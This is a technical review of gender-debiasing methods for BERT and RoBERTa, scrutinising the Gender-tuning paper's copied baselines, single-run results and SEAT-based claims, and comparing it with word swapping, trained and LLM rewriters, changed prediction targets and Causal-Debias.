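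For RoBERTa, Gender-tuning improved nine of the 18 scores, worsened eight and left one unchanged. On SST-2, the math/arts test with terms accounts for about three quarters of the net improvement, and the score on the math/arts test with names was still 1.11, a very large effect. Across the three tasks, RoBERTa's average math/arts score fell from 0.63 to 0.34, while its average science/arts score rose from 0.36 to 0.45. A method that weakened the link between men and technical subjects should have lowered both averages.

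Across both models, 20 scores improved, 14 worsened and two stayed the same. If the tests were independent and scores were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least 20 of the 34 changes would be improvements about one time in five. This count ignores the size of the changes, which averaged 0.33 for the scores that improved and 0.13 for the scores that worsened.

But part of that difference in size arises because a score that is unusually high in one training run tends to be lower in the next, and a score near zero has little room to fall. Of the nine scores that started below 0.1, eight rose and one stayed the same. Of the eleven that started above 0.4, nine fell. Two noisy runs of the same method would produce a similar pattern, but they would not be expected to lower the overall average, which fell here from 0.34 to 0.20.

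### The BERT baseline comes from another group

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning as one of their own experiments, run with Hugging Face's code. But all 54 of their SEAT scores for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning, Sent-Debias and FairFil match those in the FairFil paper by Cheng and colleagues, apart from missing decimals. Most of the scores were cut to two decimals without rounding, so 0.219 became 0.21 and 0.629 became 0.62. New training runs would not reproduce 54 scores this closely, so Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues almost certainly copied them.

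The scores for ordinary fine-tuning originally come from a 2020 paper by Liang and colleagues, so the BERT baseline for the 2023 method is a set of models that another group trained.

Reusing published SEAT scores is risky here because they depend on details of the setup, though the practice is common and saves computing time. Liang and colleagues used the uncased version of BERT-base, which converts all text to lower case, and normalised the sentence embedding before passing it to the classifier. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues don't state which version of BERT or which sentence vector they used. One of their example replacements is "She" with a capital letter, which an uncased model can't produce, although someone may have capitalised it by hand.

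The choice of baseline matters most for the 1.15 on SST-2. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 themselves with Gender-tuning, random masking and the two ablations. These four models scored 0.31, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.56 on the math/arts test with names. All are far below 1.15, even though three of them have higher average scores than the copied baseline. The 1.15 may therefore be peculiar to the 2020 model. If ordinary fine-tuning in the newer setup had scored 0.60 on this test and the same as the copied baseline on the others, its average would have been about 0.20, and Gender-tuning's average of 0.176 would be a much smaller improvement.

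Rerunning the baseline would have taken little extra work. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues report new task scores for ordinary BERT on SST-2 and CoLA, so they must have had at least those two models. Running SEAT on them only requires encoding a few hundred short sentences.

The RoBERTa comparison does not have this problem, because neither of the older papers tested RoBERTa, so its scores for ordinary fine-tuning must be new. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues write that their method outperforms the baselines for both models, but they had no Sent-Debias or FairFil results for RoBERTa to compare it with.

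### Masking random words instead

The random-masking control tests whether training on any masked words during fine-tuning would lower SEAT scores, or whether they must be gender words. It uses the same settings as Gender-tuning but masks 5% of each sentence's tokens at random.

On BERT, random masking produced higher bias scores than ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 and CoLA. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues conclude that it "significantly magnifies" the bias there, but they ran no significance test, and the comparison again depends on the copied baseline. On RoBERTa, where they trained both versions themselves, random masking slightly lowered the average bias score on all three tasks.

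Gender-tuning looks best when compared directly with random masking, a comparison that also avoids the copied scores. It has the lower average in all six cases and the lower score on 27 of the 36 individual tests. If the two versions were equally good and the tests were independent, a result at least this lopsided in Gender-tuning's favour would occur about once in 500 tries. The true probability is higher because the tests aren't independent: all six use the same model and share many words. Gender-tuning may also have had an advantage because Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues chose the weight α to suit it, and random masking may work better with another value. Even so, this is good evidence that replacing gender words has an effect that replacing random words does not.

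On QNLI, however, random masking lowered BERT's average from 0.365 to 0.178, about two thirds of the drop that Gender-tuning achieved. It also did better than Sent-Debias and FairFil, which are both designed to remove gender information. For RoBERTa, random masking accounts for half of the drop. QNLI showed the largest relative gains for both models, but much of that improvement may therefore have little to do with gender words. For BERT, it could also come from an unusually high baseline.

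The two versions also change different amounts of text. Rough estimates suggest that only about one in ten SST-2 sentences contains a gender word, so Gender-tuning leaves most sentences unchanged, while random masking affects a much larger share. A closer control would mask the same number of words in the same sentences but choose words unrelated to gender. Any remaining difference would then come from the choice of words rather than the amount of masking.

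### Did task performance improve?

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues claim that Gender-tuning both reduces bias and improves the two models' accuracy on all three tasks. Its accuracy scores are higher than those of ordinary fine-tuning in all six cases. The last column expresses the gain as a number of examples in GLUE's development sets, the labelled data that researchers normally use for such comparisons.

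| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random masking | Gender-tuning | Gender-tuning's gain over ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.97 | 92.66 | 92.10 | 1 of 872 sentences |
| BERT, CoLA | 56.51 | 56.85 | 56.60 | less than 1 of 1,043 sentences |
| BERT, QNLI | 91.30 | 91.61 | 91.32 | 1 of 5,463 pairs |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.57 | 93.92 | 93.69 | 1 of 872 sentences |
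| RoBERTa, CoLA | 57.35 | 57.55 | 58.54 | about 5 of 1,043 sentences |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.03 | 92.51 | 92.09 | 3 of 5,463 pairs |

The CoLA scores are almost certainly the usual Matthews correlations times 100, although Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues label them accuracies. They can't be accuracies, because about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable. A program that always answered "acceptable" would be about 70% accurate, and a fine-tuned BERT would not do worse. At this level, one more correct sentence adds roughly 0.25 points to the score. BERT's gain of 0.09 is smaller, which is possible if the two models get different sentences wrong.

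The SST-2 and QNLI scores confirm the sizes of the development sets. For example, 802 correct sentences out of 872 give 91.97%, and 4,989 correct pairs out of 5,463 give 91.32%. Gender-tuning's 92.10 on SST-2 is the only score in the table for these two tasks that doesn't fit exactly. The nearest possible score is 92.09, from 803 correct sentences.

A difference of one sentence is too small to show which method is better. With 872 sentences, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, seven times BERT's gain of 0.13. The error for the difference between two models is somewhat smaller, since both classify the same sentences. On QNLI's larger set, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and BERT gained 0.02. The only sizable gain is RoBERTa's 1.19 points on CoLA, which amounts to about five sentences.

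Other published scores for ordinary fine-tuning differ by more than Gender-tuning's gains. Liang and colleagues reported 92.7 for BERT on SST-2 and 57.6 on CoLA, which are 0.6 and 1.0 points higher than Gender-tuning's scores. In their work on Mask-tuning, Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues reported SST-2 scores of 92.43 for ordinary BERT and 94.49 for ordinary RoBERTa, both higher than Gender-tuning's. They tuned the learning rate, while Gender-tuning used the default, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But a slightly better learning rate seems to matter more for accuracy than replacing gender words.

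Random masking did better than Gender-tuning in five of the six cases, and better than ordinary fine-tuning in all six. With BERT, it got six more sentences right than ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 and 17 more pairs right on QNLI. These gains are small, but the Mask-tuning results also show improvement, with BERT's accuracy on SST-2 rising from 92.43 to 93.11. If training on masked words helps with these tasks, the benefit doesn't depend on choosing gender words, and choosing them may reduce it.

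Gender-tuning seems to preserve task performance better than the older methods, Sent-Debias and FairFil. Those two should be compared with the ordinary fine-tuning scores from their own papers, which were 92.7 on SST-2, 57.6 on CoLA and 91.3 on QNLI. Against those scores, Sent-Debias lost 3.6, 2.2 and 0.7 points, and FairFil lost 1.1, 1.1 and 0.5. The Gender-tuning paper compares their old scores with its own new, lower scores for ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the losses look smaller. For example, FairFil appears to lose only 0.01 points on CoLA.

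Liang and colleagues explain why removing gender from the embedding might hurt performance. CoLA depends on grammar, and a corrected embedding may no longer match the pronouns in the sentence. In sentiment data, labels can correlate with gender, so a classifier that relied on this correlation loses some accuracy without it. Gender-tuning leaves the encoder free to adapt to the task, which may be why its scores barely change. The results show no measurable loss, but they don't show an improvement either.

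### One run each, and no replication

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues report no random seeds, error bars or significance tests for Gender-tuning. In the conference's checklist for researchers, they ticked the item about error bars and whether results come from a single run, and referred to their results section, but that section doesn't contain the information. The conference organizers also ask for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, because small accuracy differences may not be significant on small test sets. The paper includes only the training sizes.

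The accuracies suggest that each result comes from one run. Of the ten new SST-2 accuracies the paper reports, including those from the ablations, nine correspond to a whole number of correct sentences out of 872. An average over five runs would match a whole number only about one time in five, because it could also fall between two. The results are therefore very unlikely to be averages, though they could be the best or the median of several runs.

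Repeated runs of Gender-tuning were clearly feasible, because Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues ran Mask-tuning with five random seeds on the same kind of graphics processor. Mask-tuning's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points across those seeds. Repeated runs would have been even more useful for Gender-tuning, because SEAT scores vary more between runs than accuracy does.

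No independent replication appears to have been published. The preprint and the conference version contain the same main results, and neither links to code for Gender-tuning. Repeating the experiments would mean guessing details that the paper leaves out, such as how the program picks replacement words and whether the two parts of the model share an encoder. Sent-Debias would be easier to rerun because Liang and colleagues released their code.

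Independent tests of other debiasing methods are a reason for caution. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* compared four debiased versions of BERT, and only two had a lower average SEAT score than the original model. The survey predates Gender-tuning. A later comparison in *GRADIEND*, covering seven language models and 16 debiasing variants, includes Sent-Debias but not Gender-tuning.

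*GRADIEND* also gives a reason not to rely on SEAT alone. Drechsel and Herbold developed a method that changes a model's parameters to shift its gender associations, and used it to make a balanced version and a deliberately male-biased version of each model. They ranked all the variants by SEAT on a scale where higher means less biased. The male-biased versions averaged 0.44, slightly better than the balanced ones at 0.42 and well above the unmodified models at 0.23. A change meant to add bias can therefore improve a model's SEAT score, and SEAT is the only bias measure in the Gender-tuning experiments.

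## Other ways to perturb gender words: rules, trained rewriters and changed prediction targets

Gender-tuning lets a masked language model choose the replacement for each gender word. In the check of 300 sentences, 36% of the model's choices were the original word or another word of the same gender. Other methods control the outcome more tightly, either by setting the replacement in advance or by changing what the model learns to predict for the masked word.

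### Swapping words by rule

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A program copies each training example, replaces every gender word in the copy with its partner from a list of pairs, and keeps the label. The model then trains on the originals and the copies together:

new data = D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

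Here D is the original dataset, x is a text, y is its label and c is the swap.

In the earlier example of 100 sentences about a nurse, 80 use "she" and 20 use "he". CDA turns these into 200 sentences, 100 with each pronoun. It also balances labels across genders. If a dataset has equally many reviews of actors and actresses, and 40% of the actor reviews and 60% of the actress reviews are negative, then after CDA half the reviews in each group are negative. A classifier therefore gains nothing by telling the two words apart. Unlike in Gender-tuning, this balance doesn't depend on the model's own predictions.

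Swapping balances only words that have a partner on the list. Yarrabelly and colleagues point to "beard" and "bikini", which are strongly tied to one gender but have no counterpart. Names are a bigger gap. To avoid nonsense such as "King Elizabeth", Lu and colleagues don't swap gender words that refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) noticed in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen the bias. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy is identical to the original, so the training data now links "he" and "executive" twice.

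Their solution is to swap names too. They paired the 2,500 most common masculine first names in US records with 2,500 feminine ones, matching names by how common they are and how strongly they belong to one gender. In WEAT tests on static word vectors, the average effect size was 0.95 when names were also swapped, compared with 1.39 for the best versions that didn't swap names.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also dropped the copying, because it produces unnatural text in which almost every word occurs an even number of times. Instead, they swap the gender words in each document with probability 0.5. In the nurse example, this gives an average of 50 sentences with each pronoun, and usually between 45 and 55 if every sentence is its own document.

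Rule-based swapping makes many grammatical mistakes. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her teacher" and to "him" in "proud of her", so the program needs a tagger to identify the word's role. Qian and colleagues tried two existing tools on a sentence about a woman who "bent over to kiss her friends cheek". AugLy produced "kiss him friends cheek", and TextFlint left the sentence unchanged.

A tagger doesn't help with words that have several meanings. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, show that Hall Maudslay and colleagues' program rewrote part of a biography as "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Another rewritten biography has Anthony "teaching herself some Python" because "herself" was missing from the list. Hugging Face's published list, which resembles Gender-tuning's, would turn "don't miss this film"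 into "don't sir this film". A masked language model would probably restore "miss".

A stricter list would prevent some of these errors. For *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) had one person review a widely used list of 222 gender pairs, apparently the same list. Only 171 pairs met their criteria, which exclude ambiguous words and words that don't refer to people.

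Despite its errors, CDA worked well in the first experiments. Lu and colleagues measured how much more readily a coreference system linked an occupation to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. Training the system on swapped text reduced this difference by 66%, while its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 67.2 to 67.4. Hard-Debias, which removes a gender direction from word vectors, reduced the difference by only 32%. However, the test sentences came from the same kind of swap as the training data, which favors CDA.

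### A rewriter trained on human examples

Instead of using rules, Qian and colleagues trained a model on rewrites written by people. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 texts and their rewritten versions. One worker marked the words that revealed someone's gender, race or age, and a second recorded which group each word referred to. A third changed the person's group and rewrote every reference to that person to match. About 70% of the rewrites change gender.

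They then trained BART, a model with 406 million parameters that reads a whole text and writes a new one. Its input is a word to change, a target group and the original text. Given a passage about Queen Victoria, the word "her" and the target "man", the model wrote about a King Victor, called him an "unmarried young man" and changed the pronouns throughout. It kept his mother female because she is a different person.

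Qian and colleagues measured the quality of the outputs by comparing them with human rewrites, using BLEU and edit distance. BLEU measures how much the word sequences overlap, with 100 for an exact match. Edit distance counts the words that would have to change to reach the human version.

| System | BLEU | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained rewriter | 86.7 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 7.88 |
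| TextFlint | 72.3 | 9.25 |

The trained rewriter is clearly better, though the test favors it because it learned from the same kind of human rewrite. Experts who checked 300 of the human rewrites marked 26% as incomplete or incorrect and 18% as having typos or unnatural wording. They also found changed facts in 45%, which is unavoidable in cases such as changing a queen to a king.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten data

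Qian and colleagues call fine-tuning on rewritten task data "fairtuning". As in Gender-tuning, the new sentence replaces the original and keeps its label. They measured the result with the fairscore, the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the rewriter alters the test examples:

fairscore = 100 × (examples whose prediction changes) / (examples that mention gender, race or age)

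The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fairtuning for the released version of RoBERTa. A lower fairscore is better. The new tasks are QQP, which involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE, which involves judging whether one statement follows from another. The third column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of examples, using the sizes of the development sets.

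| Task | Fairscore | Changed predictions | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.55 → 1.02 | 5 → 2 of 196 | 93.50 → 93.50 |
| CoLA | 6.93 → 3.78 | 33 → 18 of 476 | 61.36 → 59.71 |
| QNLI | 2.17 → 1.67 | 37 → 28 of 1,704 | 92.70 → 92.70 |
| QQP | 7.60 → 3.22 | 630 → 270 of 8,300 | 91.77 → 91.56 |
| RTE | 4.03 → 6.45 | 5 → 8 of 124 | 75.50 → 75.80 |
| Average | 4.66 → 3.23 | | 84.29 → 83.91 |

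(The average task score includes a sixth task, which has no fairscore because its answers are ratings.)

The improvement on SST-2 is a difference of only three film reviews. For a RoBERTa model that Qian and colleagues trained on a smaller collection of text, the SST-2 fairscore rose from 1.02 to 3.06, or from two reviews to six. Both changes are too small to mean much. The evidence from QQP is far stronger, because the set is large and the fairscore fell by at least 40% in all four models they tested. CoLA's fairscore also fell in all four.

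Fairtuning lowered all four models' CoLA scores by 1.0 to 1.7 points. For the released RoBERTa, this was the largest drop on any task and made up nearly three quarters of its net loss across the six tasks. The other three models dropped more on RTE, by 1.8 to 2.7 points, but RTE is a small dataset and its scores vary more between runs. The CoLA drops fit the concern that changing words is risky when the label depends on grammar, although the expert who checked 25 rewritten CoLA sentences found no wrong labels.

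A more serious objection is that the same rewriter produces both the training data and the test data. The rewriter also makes changes unrelated to gender, such as correcting capital letters. It changed "she bent over" to "He bent over", and "i would be eleven" to "I would be twenty". RoBERTa is case-sensitive, so changes in capitalization alone may alter some predictions. Fairtuning would teach the model to ignore these unrelated changes, and its fairscore would improve even if its treatment of gender stayed the same. Testing the models on swaps made by people or by rules would show how much of the improvement remains.

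The fairscore also combines three characteristics, so the size of the effect for gender alone is unknown. It counts every changed prediction as a fault, even when the rewrite has changed the right answer. On QQP, the expert agreed with the original label for only 20 of 25 rewritten pairs.

Fairtuning may not balance the data either. The program always picks a different group, so a woman becomes a man or a person whose gender is non-binary or unspecified. If the two are equally likely and every sentence changes, the 100 nurse sentences end up with 40 "he", 10 "she" and 50 "they", which reverses the stereotype. In practice, the program sometimes changes race or age instead, which leaves more of the original pronouns in place.

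Qian and colleagues also used the rewriter on RoBERTa's entire pre-training text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. This took about three days on 256 graphics processors. The share of WEAT and SEAT tests showing significant bias fell from 60.0% to 36.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning, FairBERTa's average fairscore was 3.57, slightly worse than the 3.23 that fairtuning achieved with the original RoBERTa. Doing both gave 3.19, so by this measure the pre-training added very little to fairtuning, though it took far more computation.

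### Large language models as rewriters

A general-purpose language model can rewrite a sentence from an instruction, without special training. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) compared several systems on a biography of a woman who won Miss Ukraine-Earth and Miss Earth, and whose name was spelled both Christina and Kristina. The rule-based program wrote that "he" won Miss Earth, and called the same person Joe in one sentence and Gilbert in another. ChatGPT changed the titles to "Mr." and used the name Christian throughout. Llama 3, a smaller open model, was also consistent but changed Miss Earth to "Mister Hero".

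A rewriter that is free to change the wording can add a new stereotype, as "Mister Hero" illustrates. Tokpo and Calders also found that ChatGPT tended to skip some names, especially those of public figures, and they considered it too expensive for large datasets. The cost matters less for fine-tuning, because SST-2 has only about 6,700 training sentences with a gender word, and most are short.

More recent methods combine rules with a language model. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) first swap gender words by rule, using the list from Zhao and colleagues that Gender-tuning also uses. They then use Llama 3 to rephrase each sentence and add context. They discard the 30% of sentences whose meaning is most uncertain according to the model they want to debias, and train that model on the rest.

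They tested BERT on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives a stereotyped word a higher probability than an anti-stereotyped one (50% is neutral) and how often it gives a meaningful word a higher probability than a meaningless one (higher is better).

| BERT version | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers the meaningful word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.95% | 79.87% |
| Rule-based CDA | 58.55% | 68.41% |
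| CDA with Llama 3 | 57.75% | 78.67% |

The language model mainly prevented the damage that plain swapping (CDA) did to BERT's general ability. Neither method changed the stereotype score much. After fine-tuning, the version with the language model did about as well as plain CDA on two of three tests of task-level bias.

Görge and colleagues use the language model more narrowly, to pick the replacement word in 80% of cases. The program draws the rest at random from a list. It skips sentences about politics or history, where a swap could create a false statement, and a language model then checks the grammar and facts of each new sentence. Even so, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not consistently score better on bias benchmarks after training on the corrected text. These models are much larger than BERT, and most are a different kind of model, but the result suggests that cleaner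 replacements don't guarantee a less biased model.

*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) trains the language model itself to rewrite text with less bias. The model learns from pairs of versions of the same text, one more biased than the other, and a penalty keeps its behaviour from changing too much from the original.

### Changing what the model has to predict

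Yarrabelly and colleagues leave the text as it is and change what BERT is trained to predict. They do this in extra pre-training on a collection of books, but the same prediction targets could in principle replace Gender-tuning's perturbation loss, which rewards the model for restoring "she" in a sentence about a nurse.

In one version, the model predicts a hidden gender word without access to the nouns. For "The nurse said she would be back soon", it can use only "The … said … would be back soon". The program also has to hide the nouns from every other token, or "said" could pick up information about "nurse" in one layer and pass it to the gap in the next. In other sentences, the model predicts a hidden noun without access to the gender words. This method stops training from strengthening the link between "nurse" and "she", but it doesn't directly remove a link that BERT has already learned.

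A second version adds a penalty for unequal scores within each pair of gender words:

penalty = sum over all pairs of |f(masculine word) − f(feminine word)|

Here f is the model's raw score for a word, before it converts the scores into probabilities. If "he" scores 5.0 and "she" 3.5, the pair adds 1.5 to the loss, and "he" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as "she". The penalty is zero when both words are equally likely, and it applies only while the model is predicting nouns.

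The third version hides all the gender words and 40% of the neutral ones. For each hidden gender word, the model is trained to predict the opposite of the word's real gender instead of the word itself. On its own, this would teach BERT the reverse stereotype, since the answer would be "masculine" in 80 of the 100 nurse sentences. Yarrabelly and colleagues describe it as data augmentation, so they probably use the original answers too, which would give an even split. Because this version needs no pairs, it can include words such as "beard".

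The models were tested on WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations. The score is the percentage of cases in which BERT assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence with the gender changed, so 50 is neutral. Working out whom a pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world in some of the sentences, but only grammar in others.

| BERT version | WinoBias, knowledge | WinoBias, grammar | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
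|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.54 | 60.61 | 92.6 | 57.6 | 91.3 |
| Hidden nouns | 50.76 | 52.27 | – | – | – |
| Hidden nouns and penalty | 51.52 | 54.04 | 93.4 | 54.08 | 91.3 |
| Opposite gender as answer | 50.25 | 52.53 | 92.08 | 54.75 | 90.48 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 396 sentence pairs, which would give each score a standard error of about 2.5 points. Only the original BERT's 60.61 is clearly above 50, and all three methods removed most of that bias. The differences between the three methods are too small to rank them.

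CoLA scores fell by about three points. Yarrabelly and colleagues suspect that names are the reason, because their models can't distinguish masculine names from feminine ones during this training and so may struggle with sentences such as "Harry coughed himself into a fit". The third version also gave very low probabilities to both "he" and "she" when completing "… is a doctor". This treats the two pronouns equally in a sense, but it would make the model a poor choice for filling in missing words.

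### One sentence, six methods

The table shows what each method would probably do with an invented positive review: "Emma shines as the nurse, and the script gives her time to show her range."

| Method | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Gender-tuning | No change, because "Emma" stays visible and suggests "her" for both gaps |
| Simple word swap | "Emma shines as the nurse, and the script gives him time to show him range." |
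| Swap with a tagger and paired names | "James shines as the nurse, and the script gives him time to show his range." |
| Trained rewriter, target "man" | "Emmett shines as the nurse, and the script gives him time to show his range." |
| Language model that adds context | "James shines as the nurse on a busy night ward, and the script gives him time to show his range." |
| Changed prediction exercise | No change to the text; the model predicts both gender words without access to "nurse", or learns "masculine" as the answer |

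Rule-based swapping gives the most reliable balance. The trained rewriter and the language model write better sentences, but it is unclear how much this matters for fairness. Tokpo and Calders trained BERT on deliberately gender-skewed data to sort biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. They compared how often the classifier correctly recognised one of the two classes for men and for women. The gap was 0.133 with the original data, 0.055 after rule-based swapping, and 0.057 with FairFlow, their own rewriter, which learns from automatically corrected swaps. By their measure, FairFlow's text was more fluent than the rule-based text, but it did not produce a fairer classifier. Correcting swaps from a hand-made dictionary reduced the gap slightly more, to 0.044.

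Swapping also takes the least computation. It needs a list of gender words and a tagger, and adding swapped copies of only the sentences that contain a gender word would lengthen SST-2 training by about 10%. A trained rewriter has to process the dataset once, while Gender-tuning fills in masked words again in every epoch.

Unlike the more sophisticated methods, swapping every gender word at once preserves the mismatches on which some labels depend. "The king praised herself" becomes "The queen praised himself", which is still unacceptable English. "John saw his uncle" still doesn't follow from "John saw his aunt" after the two words change places. In QNLI, a swap changes the question and the answer in the same way. The main danger is that a swap that leaves names unchanged would make sentences such as "John arranged for himself to get the prize" ungrammatical.

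Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues did not compare Gender-tuning with rule-based swapping during fine-tuning. They already had the word lists, so the comparison would have been easy to run, and it would have shown whether a masked language model chooses better replacements than a fixed list of pairs.

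## Debiasing before fine-tuning or during it

Researchers can apply most debiasing methods, including word swapping, either to the pre-trained encoder or during fine-tuning. If they debias the encoder first, one corrected model could serve many tasks. The main argument for waiting until fine-tuning comes from *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023), which reports that a debiased model becomes biased again when it learns a task.

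### Does the bias come back?

Their clearest example is Auto-Debias, a 2022 method that searches for phrases after which BERT predicts very different words for men and for women, then adjusts BERT's parameters to make those predictions more similar. The table gives average SEAT scores for BERT after Auto-Debias and four other methods. Among those four, extra dropout switches off more of the network at random during training, while Context-Debias and MABEL use losses that penalise differences between genders.

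| Debiasing before fine-tuning | Before the task | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| CDA (word swapping) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Extra dropout | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Context-Debias | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| MABEL | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning raised 13 of the 15 scores for debiased models, and the low score from Auto-Debias did not survive any of the three tasks.

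In 14 of 15 cases, the debiased model had a higher score than the BERT in the first row, which had not been debiased. This is probably because the rows come from different setups, not because debiasing first is worse than doing nothing. The scores for ordinary BERT match those from the 2020 Sent-Debias paper after rounding, so Zhou and colleagues probably reused them, as the Gender-tuning paper did. The CDA and dropout models also reached only about 81% and 82% on SST-2, some 11 points below ordinary BERT. When Hossain and colleagues trained BERT further on swapped text, it still reached 92%, so something may have gone wrong with these two comparison models.

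The starting score for Auto-Debias depends on the setup. When Galea and Borg applied the method to English BERT, the model's average SEAT score rose from 0.620 to 0.772.

The scores also tend to move towards the middle. Auto-Debias started at about the level expected by chance, so its score could not fall much. RoBERTa with Context-Debias started at 1.09 and fell to between 0.26 and 0.37 on the three tasks. Across RoBERTa and ALBERT, fine-tuning lowered eight of the 12 scores for debiased models. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning rearranges the vectors for reasons unrelated to gender. The published averages have no signs, so we can't tell from them whether the old stereotypes returned or new associations appeared.

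Zhou and colleagues cite CrowS-Pairs scores as support. A score of 50 means the model has no preference between the more and less stereotyped of two sentences. Fine-tuning on SST-2 moved the Auto-Debias model's score from 54.9 to 45.0. They count this as slightly more bias because the distance from 50 grew from 4.9 to 5.0, but the model had switched to preferring the less stereotyped sentences, so this is hardly a return of the original bias. The evidence does show that a low association score before fine-tuning does not reliably predict the score afterwards.

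### How Causal-Debias trains on the task

Causal-Debias divides the content of a sentence into parts that determine the label and parts that should not affect it. In a film review, "good" and "bad" determine the label, while pronouns should not affect it. The division depends on the task, since pronouns do matter to the answer in coreference resolution.

The method collects the task sentences that contain a gender word or a word such as "nurse" or "engineer". It then adds a copy of each with the gender words swapped by rule. For example, the review "Proves once again he hasn't lost his touch" gets the copy "Proves once again she hasn't lost her touch". The method also finds the sentences most similar to the originals and copies among 183,060 outside sentences, which come from the same collections that Sent-Debias and FairFil use. One match for this review is "sachs is a guy with impressive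 intelligence and passion", which also gets a positive label.

This last step looks risky for other tasks. Similar sentences can express opposite opinions, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, which similarity in meaning doesn't show. SST-2 has an advantage because one of the outside collections is the film-review treebank it was made from.

Training then minimises the usual classification loss plus a second term:

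loss = classification loss + τ × (mean risk + variance of the risk)

The risk is the classifier's error on one gender's version of the data, and τ sets the weight of the second term. For a task with two labels, Zhou and colleagues measure error as one minus the probability of the correct label. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for masculine sentences and 0.7 for feminine ones, the risks are 0.1 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.20 and their variance is 0.01, so the total is 0.21 when τ is 1. If both probabilities were 0.8, the total would be 0.20.

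Unequal treatment therefore adds only 5% to the term in this example. Most of the term rewards correct labels on the swapped and matched sentences, much as ordinary data augmentation does. Unlike Gender-tuning's perturbation loss, the term does not reward the model for restoring the original gender word.

The next table compares Causal-Debias with ordinary fine-tuning. Each Causal-Debias result is an average over five runs.

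| Model and task | SEAT, ordinary | SEAT, Causal-Debias | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Causal-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.18 | 0.11 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.37 | 0.15 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.41 | 0.17 | 57.6 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.48 | 0.06 | 92.8 | 92.9 |

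On BERT, the three SEAT scores average 0.12, the same as Gender-tuning's. On RoBERTa they average 0.11, against 0.29 for Gender-tuning, but the two papers also report different scores for ordinary RoBERTa. On CoLA, for instance, its score is 0.41 here and 0.21 in the Gender-tuning paper. RoBERTa also loses 3.5 points on CoLA with this method.

Some of these SEAT scores are surprisingly low, such as RoBERTa's 0.06 on QNLI, which is well below the chance level of about 0.14. Positive and negative scores from different runs could have cancelled out before absolute values were taken.

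An ablation on SST-2 suggests that most of the debiasing comes from the outside text. The version without that text had the worst SEAT score, worse even than a version that also lacked the second loss term. The extra loss therefore seems to have worsened the score when training used only task data. Gender-tuning uses no outside text, so this result doesn't support the idea that the task's own sentences are enough.

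### Can a correction carry over to later tasks?

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested the opposite strategy in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one task with debiasing, discarded the output layer, and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset without debiasing. They measured bias in the final model's decisions, which is more relevant to users than SEAT scores.

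For gender, Jin and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a small classifier is trained to predict a person's gender from the encoder's vectors while the encoder learns to make this difficult. The first task, BiasBios, is to predict people's occupations from short online biographies. Its bias score is the average gap between men and women in how often the model recognises their occupation. For the second comparison, they moved from BiasBios to coreference resolution on the OntoNotes dataset and measured the difference in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in WinoBias.

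| Training | Gap on BiasBios | Gap on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 13.83 | 8.04 |
| Earlier task without debiasing, then final task | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Earlier task with debiasing, then final task | 11.99 | 9.27 |
| Final task only, with debiasing | 9.61 | – |

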